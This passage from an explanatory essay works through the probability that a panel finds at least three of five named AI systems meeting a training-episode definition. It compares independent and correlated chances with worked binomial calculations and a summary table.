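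The choice of systems could matter too. If GPT-6.2 Astra replaced GPT-6 Astra, the older version's system card would become indirect evidence. Replacing Muse Wonder with GLM-5.2 would add a model whose published training methods allow roughly 156 turns per episode. That swap alone wouldn't change the verdict on the turn reading, but the panel would then need to find only two more systems.

### Three out of five

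Someone forecasting the panel's verdict might start by estimating the chance that each system qualifies. If each has the same chance $p$, independently of the others, the probability that at least three of the five qualify is

$$P(\text{yes}) = 10p^3(1-p)^2 + 5p^4(1-p) + p^5.$$

The three terms are the chances that exactly three, exactly four and all five qualify. At $p = 0.6$, they are about 35%, 26% and 8%, so the answer is "yes" 68% of the time. At $p = 0.8$, it is "yes" 94% of the time. Requiring a majority moves the probability further from 50% than $p$ is, because when the chances are independent, several systems are unlikely to all have the less likely result.

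But the chances aren't independent, because the same definition applies to all five systems. Suppose a forecaster gives a 60% chance that the panel will choose the token reading, under which every system qualifies, and a 40% chance that it will choose the days reading, under which none does. Each system still has a 60% chance of qualifying, but because all five qualify or none do, the probability of a "yes" is also 60%. Treating the chances as independent would give 68%. If the chance of the token reading were 80%, the probability of a "yes" would be 80%, compared with 94% under independence.

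The definition would usually leave some differences between the systems. Suppose a loose and a strict definition are equally likely, and each system qualifies with probability 0.95 under the loose one and 0.25 under the strict one. The average probability is again 0.6. At least three systems qualify 99.9% of the time under the loose definition and 10.4% of the time under the strict one, so the overall probability of a "yes" is 55%.

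| How the systems' chances are related | Average chance per system | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.6 | 68% |
| Partly shared, through a loose or strict definition | 0.6 | 55% |
| Fully shared: all qualify or none do | 0.6 | 60% |

The same panellists apply the same definition and standard of proof to every system, and developers copy one another's methods. Several companies may adopt long episodes within a year if they work well. If companies grow more secretive, the panel may have to record "unknown" for most of the list.

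A forecaster can allow for a shared definition by estimating the probability of a "yes" under each definition $d$ and weighting it by the chance that the panel will choose that definition:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sum_d P(d)\,P(\text{yes} \mid d).$$

Under the token and days readings, $P(\text{yes} \mid d)$ is already close to 1 or 0 if the panel accepts reasonable inferences. More research on individual systems would change the forecast very little for these two readings, and most of the uncertainty is about which definition the panel will adopt. Whoever convenes the panel could remove that uncertainty by publishing the definition years before 2030.
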